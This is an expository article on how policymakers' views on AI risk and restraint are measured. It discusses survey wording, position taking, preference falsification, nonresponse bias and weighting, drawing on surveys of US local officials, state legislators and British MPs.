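# How policymakers' attitudes toward AI risk and restraint are measured

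## What has to be measured, and why officials are hard to read

Policymakers' attitudes toward AI risk are what legislators, ministers, regulators and their staff believe about the dangers of artificial intelligence and what they want government to do about them. Researchers, journalists and campaign groups study these attitudes through surveys, interviews, signed statements, speeches, hearings, bill sponsorship and recorded votes. Much of the interest is in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and superintelligence, a hypothetical system that would far exceed human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Some researchers and company heads think such systems could escape human control, with catastrophic results, and officials are among the few people who could order AI development to slow down.

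The subject became part of everyday politics in the United States during 2026. In September the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development, and President Trump replied that talk of AI destroying the world was a "hoax" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Officials now have many reasons to talk about AI, which makes their statements harder to interpret.

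A member of Congress might tell a hearing that AI may threaten humanity, decline to sponsor a bill that would pause frontier development, and a month later vote for a large budget package, mostly about taxes and spending, that also blocks state AI laws. (The House passed such a package in 2025, as Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* recounts, but the Senate removed the clause.) Her remark shows that she was willing to say this on the record to that audience. She may have declined to sponsor the bill because she thinks a pause is useless, or right but politically impossible, or right only if China joins, or because she dislikes the bill's author. Her vote may have had nothing to do with AI. The three acts may therefore be consistent, even though they look hypocritical.

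### Four attitudes that one answer can run together

Attitudes toward AI risk are hard to measure partly because the term covers at least four things. An official has beliefs about how likely a catastrophe is, how bad it would be and how soon it could happen. She may have a preference for regulation, meaning any government rule on AI, most of which does not affect the pace of development. She may have a preference for restraint, which means deliberately slowing, pausing, capping or banning the development of the most capable systems. She also has some willingness to act, meaning to use time, favors, money or votes to get what she prefers.

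A person can hold one of these attitudes without the others. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said of AI on a television talk show in September 2026, "This is scary stuff." According to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, he hoped to advance a bill under which developers would test their models with government experts. That position combines fear with regulation but does not include a pause. Representative Eli Crane of Arizona asked a House roundtable in April whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction", after granting that AI was not going anywhere. At the same event, Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, said he did not think AI would kill us but that the government should seriously fund safety research. Crane's and Atkinson's remarks both appear in Office of Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk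 about AI* (2026). Conversely, a legislator who finds extinction talk silly could still back a pause to protect jobs.

The wording of a survey question determines which of the four a respondent is answering about, and readers of the results often lose track of which one it was. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, asked elected local officials whether they agreed that "AI should be regulated by the government". Someone who wants only stricter data privacy can agree with that statement. A headline writer who reports that agreement as "officials want to rein in AI" is claiming support for restraint, which the question did not measure.

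In another item, familiar from public polling, respondents say whether mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that among members of the public, 70% agreed, 11% disagreed and 19% were not sure. This item comes closer to measuring belief about the risk, but a person can give priority to a danger she thinks improbable. It also names no policy, so both Atkinson and someone who wants every large data center closed could agree with it.

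Questions meant to measure attitudes toward restraint have to mention restraint. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used items such as "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and, in a separate group, "I support banning the development of artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans". The slow-down group also included a reversed item, "I oppose government regulation that slows down AI development", to guard against acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with any statement. Respondents answered from 1 to 7, and the researchers flipped the reversed item before averaging. Suppose a person gives a 6 to all three slow-down statements, including the reversed one. The flipped item becomes a 2, and the average falls from 6 to about 4.7. The correction is only partial, because two of the three statements favor slowing and keep the average above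 the neutral 4. None of these items measures willingness to act, which for an official would require a question about what she would give up.

Support for bills is ambiguous in the same way. In September 2026, WLRN listed several bills that were before Congress or expected soon. The Frontier Act would require audits of AI developers and let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain a way to shut down their systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar were preparing a ban on superintelligence, which they later introduced together with a pause on advanced development. A count of "lawmakers supporting AI safety bills" would combine support for all three, although only the Sanders-Casar bill would restrain development from the start. The Frontier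 Act would regulate developers and allow restraint only when a catastrophic risk was imminent.

An official's support for restraint may also depend on conditions. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a September poll of 2,051 American adults in which most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Very few wanted AI stopped completely. They wanted it slowed, and most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. These views are consistent for anyone whose support for slowing depends on what China does. An official may hold the same view more deliberately, supporting a verified agreement between the two countries but opposing an American pause alone. If asked "Do you support a pause?", she may well say no, and her answer will be indistinguishable from that of a colleague who wants to race ahead. If she says yes, she will look like someone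 who would stop immediately whatever China does. A usable question has to state who pauses, for how long, and what other countries do in the meantime.

### Positions, pressures and missing opinions

Better wording would not be enough, because officials answer in front of people who can reward or punish them. In the classic account, *Congress* (1974), David Mayhew argued that members of Congress constantly engage in activities that help them get reelected. One of these is what he called position taking, which means publicly stating a judgment on anything that political actors are likely to care about. He described the position taker as "a speaker rather than a doer". Voters mostly cannot tell who caused a law to pass, so they rely on what their representative said. *Beyond the Roll-Call Arena* (Highton and Rocca, 2005) quotes Mayhew as saying that "politicians often get rewarded for taking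 positions rather than achieving effects."

Mayhew argued that taking a position is useful to a member of Congress whether or not she believes it, so her words alone cannot show what she believes. He described offices that kept two form letters on a controversial issue, one for constituents in favor and one for those against, carefully worded not to contradict each other. He expected members to make emphatic declarations when their constituents were united and to waffle when constituents were divided or unsure. His list of places where members take positions includes interviews with political scientists, which complicates research that relies on such interviews.

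The economist Timur Kuran, in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), described a narrower behavior, preference falsification. A person's private preference is the one she would express without social pressure, and her public preference is the one she conveys to others. Preference falsification is choosing a public preference that differs from the private one, according to a passage quoted in Econlib's *the prevalence of preference falsification*. Unlike position taking, which can be sincere, it is insincere by definition. Kuran told Yascha Mounk that uprisings and election upsets would not come as surprises if people's preferences were written on their foreheads. An official who privately wants AI slowed but publicly praises acceleration is falsifying her preference. So is one who privately thinks the danger is overblown but tells frightened constituents at a town hall that she lies awake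 over it.

In 2026 American officials were under pressure both to sound worried about AI and to keep quiet, so their private views could be more or less alarmed than their public statements. An October poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC found that 64% of adults, including about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans, thought AI was developing "too fast" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). That gave officials a reason to sound worried. Republicans also had a reason to keep quiet, because a president of their own party had dismissed the worst fears as a hoax.

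Donors also put pressure on officials from both sides. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) described two networks of super PACs, groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. One has links to OpenAI and the other to Anthropic, a rival company that favors stricter rules. Together they had spent more than $37 million on congressional races by June. The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* reports that Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law on safety disclosures by frontier AI companies, faced millions of dollars in hostile spending when he ran for Congress, received support from the rival network, and lost. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) relays an Intercept analysis which found that the two networks largely stopped spending after the primaries, once the public's mood was clear. An official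 who sounded more worried about AI in November than in May may therefore have been responding to a change in political pressure without having changed her mind.

Some officials may also have no settled opinion to measure. Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, studied Americans who had answered the same policy questions several times over four years. On some questions, the answers changed as if a small group had firm opinions and the large remainder were answering more or less at random. Political scientists use the term "non-attitudes" for the answers people give when they are asked about something on which they have no formed view. Converse also found that the opinions of candidates for Congress were far more tightly connected than the public's, so officials should give fewer non-attitudes on familiar questions such as taxes, but AI is not yet a familiar question.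 More than half of the local officials whom Hatz and colleagues surveyed in 2022 and 2023 did not feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI, and the policy questions offered them no "don't know" option. Some of the agreement with "AI should be regulated" may therefore come from officials without a formed view. It is impossible to tell how much from the percentages, since a person can feel ill-informed and still be sure she wants rules.

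The obvious fix is to add a "don't know" option. The usual argument for it is that people with no opinion no longer have to invent one. *The Impact of “No Opinion” Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002) weighs this argument against the possibility that the option also gives people who do have an opinion an easy way to avoid working it out. Politicians could also use it to avoid the trouble that a stated opinion might cause them.

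### Four questions to put to any evidence

An official may say different things in a floor speech, a donor call and an anonymous questionnaire without telling an outright lie, because each has a different audience. What she says depends on who she thinks will find out, so a promise of anonymity helps only if she believes it.

Interpreting an official's act requires estimating its political harm to that official at that moment, minus any political benefit. A senator risks almost nothing by calling AI scary on television when most voters agree, but may risk more by sponsoring a bill that party leaders dislike. An act that loses support from one audience can also gain support from another, as the spending around Bores suggests.

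Poll results depend on the options respondents are given. In December 2025 Fox News pollsters asked voters to choose between careful development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, but nobody could choose both care and staying ahead, or a halt. In a 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that advocates a more cautious path, 75% of Democrats and of Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be first. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* describes the careful option as preventing the release of tools that terrorists or foreign adversaries could use. The poll shows that three-quarters of voters rejected a reckless race, but it does not show that three-quarters wanted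 to slow down. Legislators also choose among options set by others, since party leaders decide what comes to a vote.

Data on officials' attitudes leave out those who don't answer. Axios asked nearly 20 Democrats who might run for president in 2028 about Bernie Sanders's call to stop building machines that humans cannot control. According to its article *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, one answered directly and about half did not respond. None endorsed the halt, and almost none criticized it. The silence is not good evidence of either opposition or private sympathy. Those who stayed quiet may well hold different views on the halt from those who talked.

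### One signal and its parts

The difficulties fit into a simple model:

observed signal = belief + audience pressure + constraint + noise

The signal is whatever an outsider can record, such as a survey answer, speech, signature or vote. Belief is the official's own view, for example of how large the danger is or whether a pause is wise. Audience pressure comes from people who can reward or punish her. Constraint is the limit on what she can choose. Noise is everything accidental, including misread questions and answers given without a real opinion.

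Pressure and constraint are easy to confuse. The doc.surf encyclopedia entry *preference falsification* distinguishes them with the example of a voter who, alone in the booth, picks her second choice because her favorite cannot win. She is choosing the best available option, and because nobody is pressuring her, she is not falsifying her preference. The same is true of a legislator who would prefer a pause but backs a testing bill because a pause could not pass.

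In a hypothetical example, three officials all score +2 on a scale from −10 (speed AI up) to +10 (stop it), meaning they mildly favor slowing it.

| Official | Belief | Audience pressure | Constraint | Noise | Observed signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed, but wary of party and donors | +7 | −4 | −1 | 0 | +2 |
| Unworried, but facing anxious voters | −3 | +5 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| No formed view | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2 | +2 |

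Nobody could tell them apart from the last column alone, because there is one equation with four unknowns, and any belief will fit if the other terms make up the difference. Repeating the question in the same setting helps a little, because accidental errors tend to cancel out, but the pressure is there every time. Surveying more officials does not remove the pressure either if members of a party all face it from the same president. A gap between Republicans' and Democrats' answers could then reflect a difference in belief, pressure or both.

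Observing the same official in a second setting tells an outsider more, but less than it seems to. If she scores +2 in a speech and +5 in a confidential interview, the three-point difference comes from the settings, apart from noise. Her belief contributes equally to both scores, so subtracting one from the other cancels it out. To work out her belief, the outsider has to assume that one setting was free of pressure and constraint, or know how much they shifted her score there.

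Knowing only the direction of the pressures on an official would still be useful. If they all work against restraint and she calls for a pause anyway, her own view of restraint is probably at least as favorable as her words. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders called for a pause on the Senate floor on 2 December 2026. His speech matches his bill, as one would expect if he sincerely believes in a pause or if his supporters reward both. In the speech he cited polls showing that most Americans oppose data centers near them and think Congress is doing too little about AI, so not all the pressure on him was against restraint.

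## Surveys of elected officials

An official who trusts a survey's promise of confidentiality can answer without worrying about voters, donors or party leaders. Researchers and pollsters have surveyed American local officials and state legislators, and British members of Parliament (MPs), about AI. Most of those who replied wanted government to regulate it or to put safety ahead of innovation. None of the published results show how many officials would pause or slow the development of frontier AI, and all but one of the surveys predate 2024.

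### How pollsters reach politicians

Hatz and colleagues recruited local officials through CivicPulse, a nonprofit that surveys local and state elected officials for researchers. CivicPulse drew random samples of elected officials from counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. It collected 524 complete responses in May and June 2022 and 504 in the same months of 2023. Because the second sample was new, the researchers could compare the two groups but could not tell whether individual officials had changed their minds. They do not give a response rate in their account of the method.

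Most of the officials who replied were men (72%), and 59% of those who gave a birth year were born in 1960 or earlier. They came from somewhat larger and more Democratic places than local officials as a whole. In 2022 the median county official in the sample served 42,360 residents, compared with 25,750 for county officials nationally. The median Democratic vote share in those officials' counties was 36%, compared with 30% nationally.

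*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports a survey of state legislators. In December 2021, the researchers emailed 7,355 legislators a link to a questionnaire that took three to five minutes, and promised to release only aggregate results. Offices in 44 states sent 129 responses, a response rate of about 2%. Nobody from California or Texas took part. Staff members could answer for their office, so some of the opinions the article attributes to legislators may be those of their aides.

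Commercial polls of British MPs typically reach about a hundred of the 650. YouGov surveyed 108 MPs online between 3 and 31 May 2023 for Appraise, a network for people who work in AI policy and advocacy (Appraise, *MP survey 2023*, 2023). Savanta surveyed 107 MPs in February and March 2025 for the Publishers Association (Savanta, 2025).

Polls of small legislatures can take a long time. Savanta's *Deliberative Democracy Polling* (2026) describes a study, not about AI, in which the company took about a month to interview 100 MPs and nearly twelve weeks to interview 40 members of the Scottish Parliament. In a poll that long on a fast-moving subject like AI, the first and last people to answer may be reacting to different news.

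A fourth kind of survey repeatedly polls a single legislature. In the Gongwer-Werth Legislative Opinion Poll, for example, members of Ohio's 132-seat General Assembly answer anonymously. The poll of 2 March 2026 included six questions about AI, and 40 members responded, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it*.

The officials who reply to a survey rarely match all officials, so pollsters usually weight the answers. For example, the sample that Jacobson and colleagues obtained was 65% Republican and 33% Democratic, while state legislators as a whole were 54% Republican and 45% Democratic. To correct for this, a pollster divides each party's share of all legislators by its share of the sample. Each Democrat's answer would then count as 1.36 answers (45 ÷ 33) and each Republican's as 0.83 (54 ÷ 65).

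Savanta weighted its 2025 sample of MPs by party, region, length of service and marginality, meaning how narrowly each member had won their seat. CivicPulse weighted by characteristics including the size of the local population and the county's vote for Joe Biden in 2020, using a procedure called raking. In raking, the pollster adjusts the weights until the sample matches the population on one characteristic, then adjusts them again for the next. Each adjustment slightly disturbs the earlier matches, so the pollster repeats the process until the sample matches on every characteristic. Hatz and colleagues used CivicPulse's weights only in their regressions, and the percentages they report are unweighted.

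Weighting corrects only for the characteristics used to calculate the weights. If the Democrats who answered a survey worried more about AI than the Democrats who didn't, counting each respondent as 1.36 Democrats would increase the error.

### Support for regulation

Hatz and colleagues found that the share of local officials who somewhat or strongly agreed that government should regulate AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023. Among Republicans it rose from 43% to 68%, and among Democrats from 75% to 84%. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022, between the two survey waves, is the obvious explanation, although the researchers say they cannot rule out other influences.

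Support rose by 25 points among Republicans and 9 points among Democrats. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant, so it may be partly due to chance. Support among Democrats also had less room to rise.

The researchers asked officials about fifteen possible federal policies, showing each official a random five, so about a third of the sample rated any one policy. Stricter data privacy regulation had the most support (80%), followed by retraining for people at risk of losing their jobs to automation (76%) and rules to make deployed AI systems safe, robust and fair (72%). Smaller majorities supported stronger antitrust policy, stricter requirements for AI in judicial decisions and bias audits of AI used in hiring. Most officials (58%) opposed universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone.

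Republicans were significantly less supportive than Democrats of thirteen of the fifteen policies, all except data privacy and a ban on police use of facial recognition. Yet the two parties had similar expectations of what AI would do. The only significant differences were on physical health and quality of life, where Republicans were slightly more pessimistic. Support for regulation was therefore a misleading measure of how much each party's officials feared AI. Republicans' lower support probably had more to do with their view of government.

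Jacobson and colleagues' results point the same way. They asked legislators to choose between two statements, one saying that it was too soon to regulate AI and the other that the risks of waiting were too large and "we should start regulating AI now". The second won 65%, with no significant difference between the parties. They also offered a choice of three approaches:

| Approach | Democrats | Republicans |
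|---|---|---|
| Government regulates AI formally | 67% | 38% |
| Government monitors, oversees and provides incentives, without formal regulation | 33% | 53% |
| Companies regulate themselves with little oversight | 0% | 8% |

(The article does not state the zero for Democrats, but the other two figures leave nothing over.)

Many of the Republicans who wanted to start regulating now evidently did not want formal regulation. They may have understood "regulating" to include monitoring and incentives, or reacted to the word "formally". Jacobson and colleagues, who also studied how several state AI laws passed, call this kind of agreement "pseudo-consensus", which may break down once legislators have to consider stronger measures.

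Only about 43 of the 129 respondents were Democrats, so each one accounts for more than two percentage points of the Democratic figure. The sample's party imbalance has a small effect on the overall result. Leaving independents aside, weighting each party by its true share of legislators raises support for formal regulation only from about 48% to about 51%. Two teams using different wording and recruitment also got similar answers from Republicans, which is mildly reassuring. Around the start of 2022, 38% of Republican state legislators favored formal regulation, and that spring 43% of Republican local officials favored government regulation.

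The Ohio poll is the only recent one, and its sample is tiny. Asked who should regulate AI, 73% of Democrats chose the federal government, 7% chose the states and 20% were undecided. Among Republicans, 28% chose the federal government, 40% chose the states, 24% were undecided and 8% thought nobody should regulate it. Axios does not give the number of respondents from each party, but these percentages fit 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans exactly, in which case the 8% would be two people.

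Adding the federal and state answers together, 80% of the Democrats and 68% of the Republicans wanted some government to regulate AI. Hatz and colleagues found a similar result in 2023, but I would not put much weight on the match, since they asked a different question of a different population, and one Republican changing their answer in Ohio would move the Republican figure by four points. The Ohio respondents disagreed more about which government should regulate AI. A Republican state legislator who prefers state rules may be expressing a view about federal power, or about her own job, more than about AI.

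### Worry about AI and its pace

Support for regulation is only indirect evidence of worry, but some of the surveys also measured it directly. Hatz and colleagues asked local officials whether AI would have an overall positive or negative effect on the United States between now and 2100. In 2022, 37% expected a positive effect and 35% a negative one. In 2023, the figures were 22% and 55%.

This question included a small experiment. Before answering, a random group of the officials read a short prompt pointing out that some children born in their community today might still be alive in 2100. The prompt made no statistically significant difference to their answers. The officials may already have been thinking about the long term, or one sentence about children may not have been enough to make them do so.

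This growing pessimism was less evident in answers to more specific questions. The researchers asked about seventeen possible effects of AI between 2025 and 2050, including effects on jobs, mental health, misinformation and war. In their main analysis, the answers did not change significantly between the two years for any of the seventeen. Officials may have become more pessimistic about AI in general without expecting any particular effect to be worse.

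Officials' specific expectations about AI probably worsened somewhat between the two survey waves, although how clearly depends on how one treats those who answered "I don't know." With so many statistical tests, some results will look significant by chance, so Hatz and colleagues applied a correction that makes each result harder to establish. Before the correction, expectations for jobs, incomes, the economy and democracy had all become clearly more pessimistic. The main analysis also counted "I don't know" as a neutral answer. When a second analysis replaced those answers with statistical estimates of what the officials would have said, there was a significant fall in expectations of benefits and a significant rise in expectations of harm to the country and the world.

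Across both years, 83% of respondents expected more surveillance, 69% more misinformation and 56% a higher probability of war between great powers. The seventeen effects did not include people losing control of AI or AI causing human extinction, the concerns behind most calls for a pause. An official worried about either could have expressed it only by answering that AI's overall effect would be very negative, an answer that a colleague worried about jobs could also have given.

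Jacobson and colleagues asked about worry with another pair of statements. Of the legislators, 73% (76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans) chose "AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern" over a statement that AI's benefits for innovation were tremendous and its risks would not be too difficult to address. Legislators who thought the benefits were tremendous but the risks were also a major concern had to pick one. On another question, 96% agreed that AI should be carefully managed, so that question does little to distinguish legislators who are worried from those who are not.

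The researchers also gave respondents a definition of AI, with examples such as diagnosing skin cancer, blocking spam and predicting what people will buy online. That definition was sensible in 2021, but it means the legislators who chose "major concern" were answering about something quite different from the systems politicians argue about now.

Only the British poll included a question about the speed of AI development. In *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI*, the journalist Thom Carter reports that 45% of MPs thought AI was developing too fast and 22% disagreed, though he paraphrases the question rather than quoting it. If the 108 MPs were a random sample of the House, the margin of error on the 45% would be about nine points either way, which would still leave more MPs agreeing than disagreeing. On a related question, 60% said they prioritized safety in the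 rollout of AI, and 14% said they prioritized innovation and growth.

A person who says AI is developing too fast does not necessarily want it slowed down. Many MPs may have meant that it is developing too fast for the regulators. Carter reports that 69% lacked confidence in existing regulators' ability to govern AI, while only 6% were confident. The parties barely differed, with 7% of Conservatives and 6% of Labour MPs confident, according to UKTN's *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds*. An MP who thinks AI has outpaced the regulators could want to hold back the companies, but could also want to give the regulators more money and staff, which would strengthen regulation without restraining development.

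A single score for "concern about AI" would hide most of the variation in MPs' views. In the same poll, 44% were more optimistic than pessimistic about AI and 27% were the reverse. Only 22% disagreed that AI was developing too fast, so some of the optimists must have agreed or not taken a side. MPs' comfort with AI also depended on how it was used. Carter reports in *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do* that 57% were comfortable with AI filtering emails for spam or fraud, while 67% were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content. Only 9% thought the impact of AI would be fairly distributed across society.

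### What officials had a chance to say about restraint

In most of these surveys, an official who wanted to halt frontier development had no way to say so. The fifteen policies that Hatz and colleagues asked about include none on slowing AI. A ban on police use of facial recognition would stop one use of AI, and more officials opposed it than supported it. Two other policies could speed up development: immigration reform for AI developers, and subsidies for making semiconductors and high-end AI hardware in the United States. Opposing them is poor evidence of support for restraint, because an official may just dislike subsidies or immigration.

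Jacobson and colleagues came closest to asking about restraint. For each of five applications of AI, legislators could answer that the risks outweighed the benefits and that "development and use should be discouraged", or that the risks outweighed the benefits but called for careful management or regulation. The article reports only the combined share choosing these two answers, so it is unclear how many legislators wanted to discourage development and how many wanted rules. The combined share was 65% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans for autonomous weapons, and 28% and 31% for self-driving cars. Even separate figures would concern particular applications, and a legislator could want to discourage autonomous weapons while welcoming increasingly capable chatbots.

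The same questionnaire also included the item "I support the development and use of AI". The article gives no percentages for this item, though the share of respondents who strongly disagreed would have been informative.

In Ohio, one legislator out of 40 respondents (3%) said AI should be avoided. Avoiding AI also differs from slowing it, since a person can refuse to use a technology without wanting to stop others from developing it.

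The surveys' age is another problem. The earliest is Horowitz and Kahn's survey of 690 local officials, published in 2021. According to Hatz and colleagues, it focused on attitudes toward adopting technologies such as autonomous vehicles and autonomous surgery, and approval varied widely between uses. Jacobson and colleagues sent out their emails before ChatGPT existed. YouGov questioned its MPs six months after ChatGPT's release, and the July 2024 general election has since replaced that House of Commons.

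These surveys are still useful as a baseline, but they describe officials' views of an earlier technology and should not be quoted as current opinion. Support for regulation among local officials rose by 18 points in a single year, so there is little reason to assume that the 2023 figures held for the next three years. The surveys also cannot show which way opinion has moved since.

The table lists the main questions in each survey and marks whether they concern restraint.

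| Survey | Question or item | What it measures | Restraint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn, published 2021 | Approval of uses such as autonomous vehicles and surgery | Attitude toward adoption | No |
| Jacobson and colleagues, 2021–22 | Regulate now, or too soon | Timing of regulation | No |
| Jacobson and colleagues, 2021–22 | Formal regulation, oversight or self-regulation | Form of regulation | No |
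| Jacobson and colleagues, 2021–22 | Social and ethical risks a major concern, or not too difficult to address | Belief about risk | No |
| Jacobson and colleagues, 2021–22 | Discourage development and use, in five applications | Preference about particular uses | Partly, but not reported separately |
| Hatz and colleagues, 2022 and 2023 | Government should regulate AI | Support for regulation in general | No |
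| Hatz and colleagues, 2022 and 2023 | Fifteen federal policies | Support for particular policies | No |
| Hatz and colleagues, 2022 and 2023 | Overall effect of AI until 2100 | Belief about effects | No |
| Appraise, 2023 | AI is developing too fast | Belief about pace | Partly, but names no policy |
| Appraise, 2023 | Safety, or innovation and growth | Priority in the rollout of AI | No |
| Gongwer-Werth poll, reported by Axios, 2026 | Which level of government should regulate AI | Preferred regulator | No |
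| Gongwer-Werth poll, reported by Axios, 2026 | AI should be avoided | Attitude toward use | No |

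## Low response rates and guarded answers

The survey results described so far depend on the assumptions that the officials who replied think like those who did not, and that their answers were frank. Researchers can easily calculate how wrong a result could be if those who did not reply hold different views, but guarded answers are harder to deal with. Researchers have invented several ways of hiding individual answers so that people can be frank, but the best known, the list experiment, requires far more respondents than most legislatures have members.

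### How much the silent officials could change

The response rate, r, is the share of the people invited to a survey who complete it. The true figure for everyone invited is an average of two groups, weighted by size:

true figure = r × (figure among repliers) + (1 − r) × (figure among non-repliers)

A pollster sees only the figure among repliers. Subtracting the true figure from it leaves the nonresponse bias:

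nonresponse bias = (1 − r) × (figure among repliers − figure among non-repliers)

If policymakers who answer a survey differ by 20 points from those who don't, a survey with a 90% response rate is off by 2 points, and one with a 2% response rate is off by 19.6. If the two groups think alike, nonresponse biases neither survey. A low response rate therefore makes a large bias possible but doesn't show that there is one.

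Some researchers have found little bias in surveys that few politicians answered. Vis and Stolwijk (2021), in *Conducting quantitative studies with the participation of political elites*, reviewed studies with response rates from 10% (mail or online surveys of American state legislators and members of Congress) to 90% (a few surveys of members of parliament). They cite an experiment by Fisher and Herrick in which about 30% of state legislators replied by mail and about 10% online, yet both samples were representative. In a much older study, Groholt and Higley's extra effort to get more replies did not bias the outcome they were interested in.

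These findings are only partly reassuring for surveys about AI. Researchers can compare a sample with the whole legislature on public characteristics such as party, gender and years in office, but they can't do the same for views on AI, because nobody knows what every legislator thinks. Those views may also affect who responds, since a legislator who thinks the subject is overblown may ignore the questionnaire.

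Jacobson and colleagues call their response rate of about 2% typical, although it is far below Vis and Stolwijk's range. Of the 129 state legislators who replied, 65% (about 84 people) said government should start regulating AI now. True support among the 7,355 invited could be anywhere from 1%, if every legislator who did not reply thought it was too soon, to 99%, if all of them wanted to start now. Both of these worst-case bounds are implausible, but the replies alone cannot rule them out, and any narrower range depends on an assumption about the legislators who did not reply.

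It is more useful to ask how different the silent legislators would have to be for the majority to disappear. That happens when

0.0175 × 65% + 0.9825 × (support among non-repliers) = 50%

which gives 49.7%. If support among the non-repliers was below that, most state legislators did not want to start regulating. The gap between the two groups would have to be about 15 points, which is large but quite believable. The rival statement was that it was too soon to regulate because "we don't know enough about it yet". A legislator who had paid no attention to AI would have had good reason to choose it, and also little reason to open the survey.

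The small sample is a lesser problem. If 129 randomly chosen legislators had all answered, the margin of error on the 65% would be about 8 points, and the result would be fairly strong evidence of majority support. But even a large sample would not guarantee a majority if many people had refused to answer. At least 77% of legislators would have to reply for 65% support among them to guarantee a majority regardless of what the others thought.

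Some respondents also skip questions. Jacobson and colleagues used twelve questions in one of their analyses, and 38 of the 129 respondents left at least one of them blank. Vis and Stolwijk cite research suggesting that elites who agree to take part usually skip fewer questions than the general public. Reluctance to commit to a view on a new subject may explain some of the blanks here, but so may interruptions.

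### What weighting can repair

Weighting works well when a sample has the wrong mix of some known group. This survey had too few Democrats, who favored formal regulation more often than Republicans (67% against 38%), so it understated support. Leaving out the few independents, the sample was 33.7% Democratic and 66.3% Republican, and the true shares were 45.5% and 54.5%. The calculation is:

unweighted: 0.337 × 67% + 0.663 × 38% = 48%

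weighted: 0.455 × 67% + 0.545 × 38% = 51%

The correction is only a little over 3 points, but it seems more important because it moves support across the 50% line. It equals the error in the Democratic share (about 12 points) multiplied by the gap between the parties (29 points). Weighting by party would change very little on whether to start regulating now, because the parties did not differ significantly on that question.

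Weighting by party cannot correct for a sample that over-represents people already interested in AI. In the following invented example, a fifth of legislators in each party are interested in AI. These legislators are more likely than their colleagues to want regulation now and much more likely to answer the survey.

| Group | Share of legislators | Response rate | Share of replies | Want regulation now |
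|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interested in AI | 20% | 6% | 68% | 75% |
| Not interested | 80% | 0.7% | 32% | 43% |
| All legislators | 100% | 1.8% | 100% | 49% |

Only 49% of these hypothetical legislators want regulation now, but 65% of the replies favor it, because interested legislators send in two-thirds of them. The overall response rate and the observed support both match the real survey. Interest is equally common in both parties, so the sample has the right party balance, and weighting by party would not change the 65%. Weighting by interest would correct the estimate, but only if the pollster knew how many legislators were interested.

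During the 2020 American election, Democrats were more willing than Republicans and independents to take part in polls, according to research that the political scientist Josh Clinton conducted with John Lapinski and Marc Trussler and discussed in an interview with the Niskanen Center. Common corrections did not solve the problem, because the members of each party who responded differed from those who did not.

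Researchers could use public records of bill sponsorship to partly check who responds to surveys of state legislators. Jacobson and colleagues asked respondents whether they had proposed or sponsored AI legislation. If respondents had sponsored AI bills far more often than legislators in general, the sample would clearly lean toward people engaged with the subject. The check would miss legislators who follow AI closely but sponsor nothing, and aides who answered for their office would complicate it.

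Incentives to reply can further skew a sample toward people interested in the topic. Money is often inappropriate for politicians, and Vis and Stolwijk describe a 1979 study in which offering experts $25 or $50 made no significant difference to the response rate. They relay a suggestion to promise participants a practical report of the findings instead. Jacobson and colleagues did offer a report, but a report about AI appeals most to legislators interested in AI.

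### A larger share of a smaller body

YouGov's 2023 poll for Appraise covered 108 of the 650 British MPs, or about 17%. For a random sample of 108 people and a figure near 50%, the usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 108), or 9.4 points. That formula assumes the population is far larger than the sample. Because the poll covered so much of the House, the margin can be multiplied by the finite-population correction, √((650 − 108) ÷ (650 − 1)), which reduces it to 8.6 points.

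The margin of error covers only random sampling error. If the MPs who took part differed by 10 points from the rest, nonresponse bias would add an error of 8.3 points (0.83 × 10), almost as large as the margin. The worst-case bounds on the share of MPs who thought AI was developing too fast, which was 45% in the survey, run from 7% to 91%. They are narrower than the bounds for the state legislators but still too wide to be useful for most purposes.

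Reaching more MPs would help, and so would making their decision to take part depend less on their interest in AI. MPs who are bored by AI have less reason to decline a survey on many subjects that includes a few questions about AI than a survey about AI alone.

### What anonymity can do

Officials who reply may still give guarded answers. Promising them anonymity should relieve some of the pressure to do so, and it also affects who takes part. In Duck of Minerva's *Elite Experiments* (2021), scholars who had worked with elites wrote that people were more likely to participate if they felt safe, for example because researchers had promised them anonymity. Without that promise, the officials with the most to hide may not take part.

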